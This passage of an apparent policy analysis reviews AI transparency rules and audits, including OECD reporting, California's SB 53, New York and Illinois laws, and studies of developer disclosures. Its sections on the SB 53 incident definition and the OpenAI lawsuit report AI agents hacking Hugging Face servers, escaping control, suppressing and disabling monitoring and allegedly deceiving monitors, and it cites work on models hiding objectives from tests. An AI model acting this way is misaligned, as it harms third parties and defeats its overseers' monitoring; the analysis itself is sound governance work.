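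The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on specific models, and only one wrote mainly about specific models. The questionnaire allowed all three approaches. For example, it asks whether an organisation publishes its safety test results but does not require the results themselves. Reports are due once a year, whether or not the company has released a model. The OECD's experience is therefore fairly good evidence about how companies would write a safety framework, but much weaker evidence about how they would write a transparency report, which has to give one model's results by a release date.

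Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026, after a second pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new form is simpler, covers AI agents, and has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that deploy AI. Participants in the first public round had asked for such tailored questions. The request for a shorter form dates from the 2024 pilot, about 20 months before the OECD released this version, which it described as streamlined. The rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* still required full publication and did not provide for checking the substance of the answers.

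### Voluntary access in the United States

The US government has tried a different kind of disclosure, in which its own staff test the model. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the office that later became CAISI access to new models before release. Late that year the office and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These described what the models could do but did not evaluate the agreements, so a legislature could not learn from them whether early access had changed a release decision or what it had cost the companies.

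The executive order of June 2026 set the window for early government access at up to 30 days, but an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90. According to the newsletter essay *Free to Build*, the White House shelved that draft in May after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. If this account is right, the companies influenced the trial before it began. A government that depends on volunteers has to offer terms they will accept, so it can test only those terms. A 30-day window cannot show whether testers would find more in 90 days, or how much a longer wait would cost developers.

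The public has also seen little evidence about the 30-day version. In September the government had still not published the procedure, and outsiders could not check who had joined, what the testers had found or how much work participation required. According to *Free to Build*, a bipartisan House draft from June would have written CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year to oversee evaluations of frontier models. Passing it would have made the office permanent without a public evaluation of its voluntary work.

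The Commerce Department came closer to trying out a reporting duty and then imposing it. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies training models with more than 10^26 operations report to it every quarter, including on their safety tests and security measures. The bureau had run a pilot survey earlier that year, according to the department's announcement. The proposed rule rested on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the bureau had finalized the rule. The survey may have improved the bureau's questions, but the bureau does not appear to have published the results, so it is hard to tell whether they changed the proposal, and a later Congress would have no public evidence from the survey to use.

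### Developers who stay out

The OECD's results may not apply to a national law if the organisations that volunteered differ from those the law would cover, a problem known as selection bias. The 24 organisations that had reported by late November 2025 included nine from Japan and seven from the United States. Three had fewer than ten employees, and one was a South Korean preparatory school. Perhaps five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) built general-purpose models at or near the frontier.

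Meta and Mistral AI had helped shape the form but had not submitted a report by then, and xAI had not submitted one either. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 contributors had submitted a report, although some were research or testing bodies with less reason to do so. The first public round therefore lacked several organisations that a frontier AI law would probably cover, and many of those it included would never fall under such a law.

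More participants will not necessarily solve this, because the total can grow even as the companies that matter most to a frontier law drop out. The OECD's list of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use version 2.0 included Mistral AI, OpenAI and the Paris transport operator RATP, but not Anthropic or Google, which had both reported in the first round. Those two may have reported since, as organisations could take part without pledging.

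The on-time filing rate in a voluntary trial can differ greatly from the rate under a law, because some developers do not take part. Suppose, for illustration, that a law would cover ten developers, each releasing the same number of models, and that six join a trial and file 90% of their reports on time. Under the law, the overall rate would be 54% if the other four never filed on time and 94% if they always did. Data from the six volunteers alone cannot narrow that range. The range also assumes that the volunteers would file on time just as often once the law compelled them.

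The bias from using volunteers is less serious when testing whether the form is clear. If a willing company's lawyers cannot understand an instruction, an unwilling company's lawyers probably won't either, and may exploit the ambiguity. Evidence that a question is unclear should also apply to a mandatory form. Evidence about burden needs more caution because the bias can run in either direction. Companies that already publish most of the information are more likely to volunteer, which makes reporting look less burdensome than it would be for other companies. But a volunteer that hopes to impress customers may write 60 pages where a reluctant company would write ten.

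Volunteers can also point out missing topics. Reporters in the first round wanted regular updates to cover new risks, and version 2.0 added AI agents. But volunteers have little reason to propose questions that would embarrass them. All six requests that the OECD counted in the 2024 pilot would have made the form easier or safer for the organisations filling it in, and none would have required them to disclose more.

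### Truthfulness and safety

An organisation that submits a Hiroshima report attests that the report is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD's staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The OECD can remove an organisation from its public list for inaccurate information or for conduct that contradicts its report, but someone first has to discover the problem. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as "voluntary, self-attested and unverified".

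Participants have also resisted public comparison. When Ema and colleagues presented a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting in June 2025, some strongly objected. The OECD's summary of the first round records the same objection, on the grounds that rankings could penalise honesty and deter participation. The concern about honesty is valid as long as nobody verifies the reports, because a company that admits a weakness may rank below one that conceals it. The concern about participation applies only to a voluntary scheme, because a company cannot opt out of a legal duty if it dislikes its score. A legislature therefore need not give up comparisons just because volunteers would not accept them.

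The effects on safety are even harder to establish. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly distinguish practices already in place from those they were planning or piloting. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other measures of how well the tests worked. The reporting organisations also described better internal coordination, which could plausibly improve safety, but the evidence for this is their own account of an exercise they volunteered for.

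Annual reports could eventually provide better evidence if each one listed which practices had changed since the previous report and when. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies explain such changes and say whether the form or something else prompted them. An evaluator could then look for changes that followed the first report and check some of them against internal records. But a company might have made the same changes without reporting, and a trial made up entirely of volunteers has no comparable group of non-reporters to rule that out.

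## State laws as trials: California, New York and Illinois

State laws avoid the main weakness of the OECD's trials, voluntary participation, because they bind every developer that meets the legal threshold. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and has the longest record. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) applies from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. The three laws differ in design, but their effects will be hard to separate because they overlap in time and apply largely to the same companies.

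California reached its current law by weakening a stricter proposal. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to accept outside safety audits and build an emergency "kill switch", and would have made their liability for harm clearer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He then convened the expert group that produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). A 2025 California Assembly analysis describes amendments to SB 53 that would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final text dropped this requirement, so California has been trying out disclosure without compulsory outside checks.

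### Who has to publish, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a general-purpose model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company can also cross the threshold by improving an existing model. A frontier developer has further duties as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

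The first of these, the safety framework, must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer chooses how to address each topic. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* states that frameworks must include independent assessments, but the Act only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties. Once a developer has published its framework, failing to comply with it violates the Act.

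A developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must list its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Only large developers must also report on risk, by summarizing their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow the framework. A developer can meet these requirements by including all the information in a system card.

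The Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company can therefore let outside testers examine a model for weeks without publishing a report, but letting a power company use it for everyday work would trigger the duty to publish. The developer also explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. If it requires a large change, it can make several updates without publishing again.

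Like Anthropic's proposal, the Act lets developers redact sensitive information if they describe and justify the omission. They must keep the full version for five years, which lets the Attorney General compare it with the published text if a dispute arises.

### Confidential reports and penalties

Other information goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. Large developers send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it.

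If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to notify the appropriate authority, which could be a police force instead of the Office of Emergency Services. An evaluator who looked only at the office's files could miss the most urgent warnings.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish the basic report and report incidents, but the Act sets no civil penalty if they don't. Comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of a possible fine, because they also differ in size and in what they have to publish.

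From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions that determine whom the law covers. These provisions make SB 53 somewhat more like a pilot than an ordinary statute. But none of the three bodies has to find out what the law cost developers or whether it changed what they do. If only a few companies file incident reports, the Office of Emergency Services may also have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

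### What New York and Illinois could add

The table sets out where the New York and Illinois laws depart from California's on timing and outside checks.

| Feature | California's SB 53 | The other state's law | What the difference could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | New York: January 2027 | Little, because the main developers already publish under California's law |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | New York: 72 hours | How much a developer can usefully report on the third day |
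| Independent audit | None; large developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Illinois: every year from 2028 | How often an auditor disagrees with the developer's own account |

Staggered start dates usually help researchers measure a law's effect, because places that adopt the law late serve as a comparison until their own version begins. Here, that comparison would need developers covered by New York's law but not California's, and the well-known ones do business in both states. If their reports improve in 2027, the cause could be the New York law, the lawsuit against OpenAI, the external audits promised in the White House accord, or something else.

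The reporting deadlines allow a better comparison because New York and California could receive reports on the same incident, involving the same company and model. Suppose that in March 2027 a developer discovers an incident that both states' laws cover. It would have to report the incident to New York within three days and to California within 15. Officials could compare the two reports to see what the extra 12 days added, such as a confirmed cause or a fuller list of the systems affected.

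This could still fail if the company sends both states the same document on the third day, or if the two laws define a reportable incident differently. The officials would also need permission to exchange confidential reports. SB 53 lets California pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which may not include an agency in New York.

Illinois could provide the most useful evidence, because an auditor with access to a company's test records can check them against what the company published, without needing a comparison state. If auditors found that one report in ten omitted a serious result, that would be direct evidence about self-reporting, and it would probably hold for the same companies' reports in California. It would be much harder to show that audits made companies more careful, because California expects to have its own approved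 verifiers by then.

### The first eleven months

There is no official count of the documents that companies have published under SB 53. The Act requires them to post frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, but it doesn't create a central register or a public list of the companies it covers. Outsiders can count the published reports but can't easily tell which are missing.

The count would be a poor measure of the law's effect because the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the California Legislature acknowledged in the Act. The Legislature complained that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It is therefore more useful to compare the content of documents from before and after January 2026, which outside researchers can score.

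The public also won't know how many incident reports the Office of Emergency Services has received until the first annual summary appears. The Act exempts the reports from California's public records law, along with summaries of internal risk and whistleblower reports. The Legislature reasoned that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

There is little public evidence about non-compliance. Controlplane Labs' *They asked for regulation* claims that the industry broke SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect, and dates the first test to February 5, 2026. This is one website's allegation, and no published ruling has settled it. Similar allegations will probably recur, because SB 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties. If a company promises in its framework to apply a safeguard to every model above a given level of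 danger, anyone can compare that promise with the system card. Whether a mismatch is a violation depends on how precisely the company worded its promise.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has been more active since the summer. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, a subpoena served on OpenAI at the end of September, and broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law. Bonta sued OpenAI in November. He wants the company to monitor its agents and secure its testing environments, and is seeking $2,500 for each violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Press accounts name two grounds for the suit, public nuisance and unfair competition. Both are much older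 than SB 53, so a ruling on them might not settle what the disclosure law requires.

The investigation has nevertheless produced information missing from the published documents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

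### Whether OpenAI had to report the July attack

California did not require OpenAI to publish a transparency report for the unreleased model that took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. But the duty to report incidents applies to any frontier model, released or not, and the state's reporting form must ask whether the incident involved internal use. Whether OpenAI had to notify California therefore depends on whether the attack fits one of the four categories in the Act's definition of a critical safety incident.

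Three of the categories require harm that published accounts of the attack do not describe. One covers unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and another covers loss of control of a model, but both apply only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The Act defines catastrophic risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, so this category is most naturally read as requiring a disaster on that scale.

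The remaining category, which requires no injury, covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. CalMatters omits this category when it describes how high the law's reporting threshold is, but this category is the most likely to cover the July attack.

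Each part of the test can be disputed. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. The system used those techniques against Hugging Face, while the Act's test concerns deception of OpenAI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models concealed their misbehavior and tried to deceive monitors. That conduct would fit the definition better if he can show that it happened in this attack.

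The exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, so the testing OpenAI was doing at the time would not qualify if it measured some other ability. On increased risk, Bonta's office describes hundreds of agents acting together for more than two days. OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI could still argue that the danger never approached 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

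On the public facts, the attack may have been reportable, but the law's text doesn't settle this. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, Governor Newsom asked officials to consider extending the definition to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that companies had recently reported. This suggests that he doubted whether the existing definition was wide enough. If it did cover the attack, OpenAI's report was due by August 5, assuming the company had discovered the attack by July 21, the day it announced it. Whether OpenAI filed a report is not public.

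A later disclosure fits the definition more closely. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Those agents were acting against OpenAI's own controls, apparently outside any test designed to provoke such behavior. It is still unclear whether suppressing an alert counts as deception and how much it raised the risk of catastrophe.

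A company's lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the year's best-known AI incident was reportable, and drafters of a national law can avoid that ambiguity. But under a wider definition that counted every loss of control, OpenAI alone might have sent more than 80 reports, and the Office of Emergency Services would have had to work out which of them mattered.

The confidential summaries of internal risk could provide a better test of SB 53 than the incident reports. On the default schedule, large developers had two quarters to send them before the attack. An official with access to OpenAI's summaries could check whether they mentioned the weaknesses that the agents later exploited. If they did and nobody acted, the state needs more staff or stronger powers. If the weaknesses were missing, the duty failed to produce the information it was meant to.

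### Intentions and verified facts

Critics of SB 53 object that it makes companies disclose their intentions without requiring anyone to verify the facts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". The law's text supports much of this criticism. No official has to test the model or read the underlying records, so a careful developer and a careless one could publish very similar documents.

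Readers can learn from a framework what monitoring a company intends to do, but they cannot tell whether its staff are doing it. After the July attack, for example, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to NPR.

Defenders reply that a narrow law is a sensible start. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation while giving the state the data it needs to address risks as they emerge, but adds that the law's value will depend on how California implements it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise describes a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

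The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. A company that lies in its transparency report takes a legal risk that it would not take by lying in a Hiroshima report.

These protections work better against lies than against vagueness. Because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to promise less. Instead of committing to run a particular test before every release, which is easy to enforce, it could promise to "consider appropriate testing", which is almost impossible to break. The ban on misleading statements also exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that honestly overrates its safeguards may not have broken the law.

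Ziosi and colleagues call the approach "trust but verify", but the Act relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a model or demand test records. The Attorney General can investigate, though the dispute over OpenAI's subpoena answers suggests that this can be slow. Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One of the writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

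### What California decided to change

California began to supply the missing verification in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Newsom's order gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and until December 1, 2027, for a second set of duties, apparently those concerning the registry. One of the questions in his order was whether developers should have to use the auditors.

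The agency answered yes in an 85-page report, which Newsom released on November 18. The table compares SB 53 with the report's main recommendations, as described by Newsom's office, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

| Subject | SB 53 | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
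| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets baseline standards |
| Outside checks | Large developers disclose how far evaluators took part | Licensed verifiers test models from training onwards and give regulators unredacted findings |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, for four categories | Within 48 hours, for a wider range of incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for employees who handle critical safety risks | The same protection for contractors and former employees |
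| Use of AI to develop AI | No separate disclosure | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state may cap it |
| Emergencies | No power to stop a model | Officials can order an immediate shutdown, which the developer can challenge in court |

Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies that use them. To reduce this pressure, the agency's report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire their own. Illinois will face the same problem when its audits begin.

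It is less clear that California learned these lessons from SB 53 itself. Outside audits and the kill switch were already in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed before SB 53 existed. The agency finished its work before the first annual incident summary was due. It did consult the Office of Emergency Services, which holds the confidential reports, but outsiders cannot tell whether those reports influenced the advice. No published figures show how quickly companies filed under the 15-day rule, so the case for 48 hours rests on general reasoning about emergencies. The July attack and the investigation that followed probably changed more minds than any document filed under the Act.

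The changes would also make SB 53 harder to evaluate. If legislators shorten the deadline and widen the definition at the same time, nobody will know which change caused a rise in reports. The Office of Emergency Services could partly solve this by noting whether the old definition would have covered each new report.

None of the recommendations had become law by early December. On December 1, Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue another order the following week to help agencies prepare, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. A special session would allow the new rules to take effect immediately, and the original version of SB 53 may then have been in force for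 little more than a year.

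## What audits of published disclosures have found

California keeps no public register of the documents that SB 53 requires, so outsiders have to find, read and score them. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 did similar work on documents that AI developers had published, some voluntarily and some because the law required it.

When a law requires a company to publish a transparency report on a new model, an auditor can ask whether the report exists, whether it is complete, whether it is true, and whether anyone acted on it, for instance by delaying the release or refusing to buy the model. Anyone can answer the first two questions by looking for the report online and comparing it with a checklist. Testing its truth usually requires access to the company's records, and finding out whether anyone acted on it requires learning why companies, customers and officials made their decisions. A good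 result on one question is weak evidence of a good result on the next, because a complete report can still be false, and people may not read a report even if it is true.

### Whether the documents exist

The European Union offers the clearest test of whether required disclosures exist, because its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires companies to publish a document in a set format. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and penalties for breaking them followed on 2 August 2026, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice written by 13 independent experts, or in another way. The Act requires them to publish little apart from a summary of the data used to train each model, which must follow the EU AI Office's template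 whether or not they signed the code.

Five days after penalties became possible, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab found 39 summaries and judged that 20 models still lacked one, leaving out models for which enforcement starts only in 2027. Google published a single summary for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones for models in the same family. The 39 summaries therefore cover an unknown number of models, and the share of models that comply cannot be calculated from these counts.

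The figure of 20 also depends on AIAL's reading of the law, which no regulator has confirmed. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL concedes that OpenAI may not have to publish a second summary if Sol is built on Luna and the two don't differ significantly. Some of the 20 may exist but be hard to find, since AIAL came across several summaries almost by accident, and OpenAI keeps its own on a general help page about the AI Act. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which AIAL found a summary.

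### How complete they are

AIAL graded 38 of the 39 summaries against the Act and the official explanatory note. Most earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The letter grades involve judgement, but anyone can check the omissions behind them. The template includes a question about which internet domains a company crawled, but no company named specific websites. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so readers cannot tell which pages went into the model. Mistral did not identify its crawler, information that website owners would need to block it.

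AIAL's account makes the case against the summaries but doesn't include the companies' replies or their reasons for leaving things out. For the companies' side, AIAL points to a Euractiv article that quotes developers and the AI Office. The article's headline describes the labs as "at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures".

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, which range from the resources used to build a model to its effects once people use it. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then challenge the results. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

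A few of the indicators resemble what a transparency report should contain. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risk, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. SB 53 now requires large developers to report on risk tests and outside evaluators, so these 2025 figures are a useful baseline for some of the companies it covers.

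The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but this overstates the decline in disclosure because the researchers changed the test. They kept only nine of the 100 indicators the same, made several others stricter, and assessed a different set of companies. Still, some companies clearly disclosed less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on.

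The scores also depend on whether a company is willing to take part. In 2025, 30% of the companies approached agreed to prepare a report for the index, down from 74% the year before, according to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The researchers wrote reports for six companies that had not prepared their own, including Anthropic and xAI. On average, these reports scored about half as much as those that companies wrote themselves. Companies writing their own reports could add information that the researchers could not have found, but the companies that declined may also have been more secretive in general.

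Safety frameworks look even less complete, at least against a demanding standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Phrases such as "we may consider" received lower marks than firm promises. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Six other companies that had promised a framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul had not published one.

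Low scores are unsurprising when a young industry is judged by criteria from much older ones. But a company could reach 54% by matching the best of the 12 on every criterion, so much of the shortfall comes from omitting things that a competitor has already written down. Copying competitors would not help much with defining how much risk to accept, because every company scored below 25% on that.

Stelling and colleagues checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could score well for setting a danger threshold even if it was far too high. Rankings also depend on which documents the assessor reads. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% on their frameworks alone, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework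 of G42, an AI company that came third. They disclose this, but it is a reason to treat G42's rank with some care.

### Promises that change without notice

A framework that is complete today may change by next year. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about the change. xAI published no such account for any of its four revisions in the sample.

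The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. Readers would have missed 64% of them on Zhu's strict test, which requires an account to convey that a commitment changed and in which direction. They would have missed 30% on a lenient test, which requires an account only to mention the kind of commitment affected. For instance, Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, such as doubling its earlier rate. It removed the doubling figure in a revision whose announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

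Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, deleted them or moved them to another document. Companies left 70% of these changes unannounced on the strict test, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The people who write announcements may be more eager to describe what they have added, so this difference doesn't prove that companies were hiding anything.

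The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict figure fell to 49%. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, although Anthropic is one of the companies in the sample. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the documents independently. When two further Claude models judged whether a company had announced a change, they agreed with Zhu's codes less often than researchers normally require. Zhu has released the documents and every coding decision, so others can repeat the work.

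Current legal duties do not require companies to list their changes. SB 53 requires the new text and a justification. Signatories to the EU code must give the AI Office each update within five business days, along with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company could probably meet either requirement by stating that it had made its safeguards less prescriptive, without saying which ones. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, or publish a marked-up copy. Of the problems these audits found, this may be the easiest for a drafter to fix, because the company already has both versions.

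### Whether the statements are true

None of the five studies compared a company's statements with its internal records. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used the widest range of evidence, including news investigations, safety incidents, independent benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine companies it graded answered. Seven outside experts used evidence up to 3 June 2026 to grade the companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

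The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and some of its indicators reflect that. One records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A developer could do badly on both and still publish accurate reports. The outside experts provide some protection against bias, but the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. The institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence to assess safety frameworks, so its results on frameworks do not independently confirm those of Stelling and colleagues.

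Outsiders can sometimes tell that a company has broken a commitment without seeing its internal records. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which companies usually publish such results. Outsiders can only do this when the failure is publicly visible. Private information has so far come out mainly through legal powers, as in the California attorney general's investigation of OpenAI.

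Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testing a model's behavior can show that it has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks a hidden objective. A model that conceals the objective during tests would produce the same results as one that never had it. They want evaluators to examine the model's internal workings as well, but accept that the methods are not yet mature enough to settle the matter. Theirs is a position paper, not an audit, but it implies that an auditor with full access to the test records might confirm that a transparency report matches every test the company ran and still not know whether the model is safe.

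The table compares the five studies.

| Study | Does it exist? | Is it complete? | Is it true? | Did anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIAL | Counts training-data summaries | Grades them against the Act and official guidance | Not checked | Not measured |
| Wan and colleagues | Looks for information on 100 points | Scores each point yes or no | Not checked | Records only how companies responded to the index |
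| Stelling and colleagues | Names six companies with no framework | Scores 65 criteria | Gives one example of a broken promise | Not measured |
| Zhu | Looks for an account of each revision | Checks whether it covers each material change | Compares it with the framework's text, not with practice | Not measured |
| Future of Life Institute | Looks for frameworks and other policies | Experts judge them together with other evidence | Assumes official reports are truthful | Not measured |

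### Whether anyone acted on them

The best evidence that anyone responds to these audits is what companies did after Wan and colleagues sent out their initial scores. Companies clarified, corrected or added information on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost ten points. Some also disclosed for the first time how they protect their models from theft. This suggests that an audit can get companies to publish more, but it is not evidence that anyone used the information.

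There is weak evidence that business customers read disclosures. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored, on average, more than twice as high as those serving both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks and therefore wants to know more about it. If they are right, disclosure affects at least some purchases. But only four companies sell mainly to businesses, one of which, Amazon, scored 39, and nobody asked their customers what they had read.

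No study examined whether a published document had led a company to delay a release or strengthen a safeguard, or an official to open an investigation. Any of these outcomes would be a more direct measure of a trial's success than a higher transparency score.

### Whether a legal duty changed anything

The eight companies in the index that signed the EU's code of practice, including xAI, which signed only part of it, scored 11.2 points higher on transparency, on average, than the five that did not sign. Wan and colleagues nevertheless believe the code had not yet influenced the scores, because it came out midway through their research and penalties were still a year away. Their caution is more credible because Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, also helped write the code.

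The companies also chose whether to sign, so the comparison has the same selection bias as the OECD's trials. There are so few companies that one company can change the result. Based on the published scores, leaving out IBM cuts the gap from 11.2 points to about 4. Also leaving out AI21 Labs, the highest-scoring non-signatory, raises it to about 12.

Part of the gap may also come from who wrote the reports. Five of the eight signatories wrote their own, compared with two of the five non-signatories. Signatories scored about 8 points higher than non-signatories among companies that wrote their own reports, and about 2 points higher among the rest. Mistral, the only EU-based company in the index, signed the whole code and scored 18.

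Zhu's data allow a rough comparison of revisions made before and after SB 53 took effect. On the strict test, companies left 60% of material changes unannounced in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. Zhu draws no causal conclusion, and several details support that caution. Only two companies appear in both periods, and Anthropic's share rose from 56% to 67% while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The later group also includes Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover. Because the law requires a justification rather than a list of changes, a company could comply fully without improving on this measure.

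The Future of Life Institute's grades cover the same period and are even harder to interpret. Of the eight companies graded in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, one improved, four got worse and three stayed the same, but the institute added indicators on military use and safety incidents between the two editions, and the overall grade covers much more than disclosure. The institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though several of the leading ones also weakened their promises to pause development.

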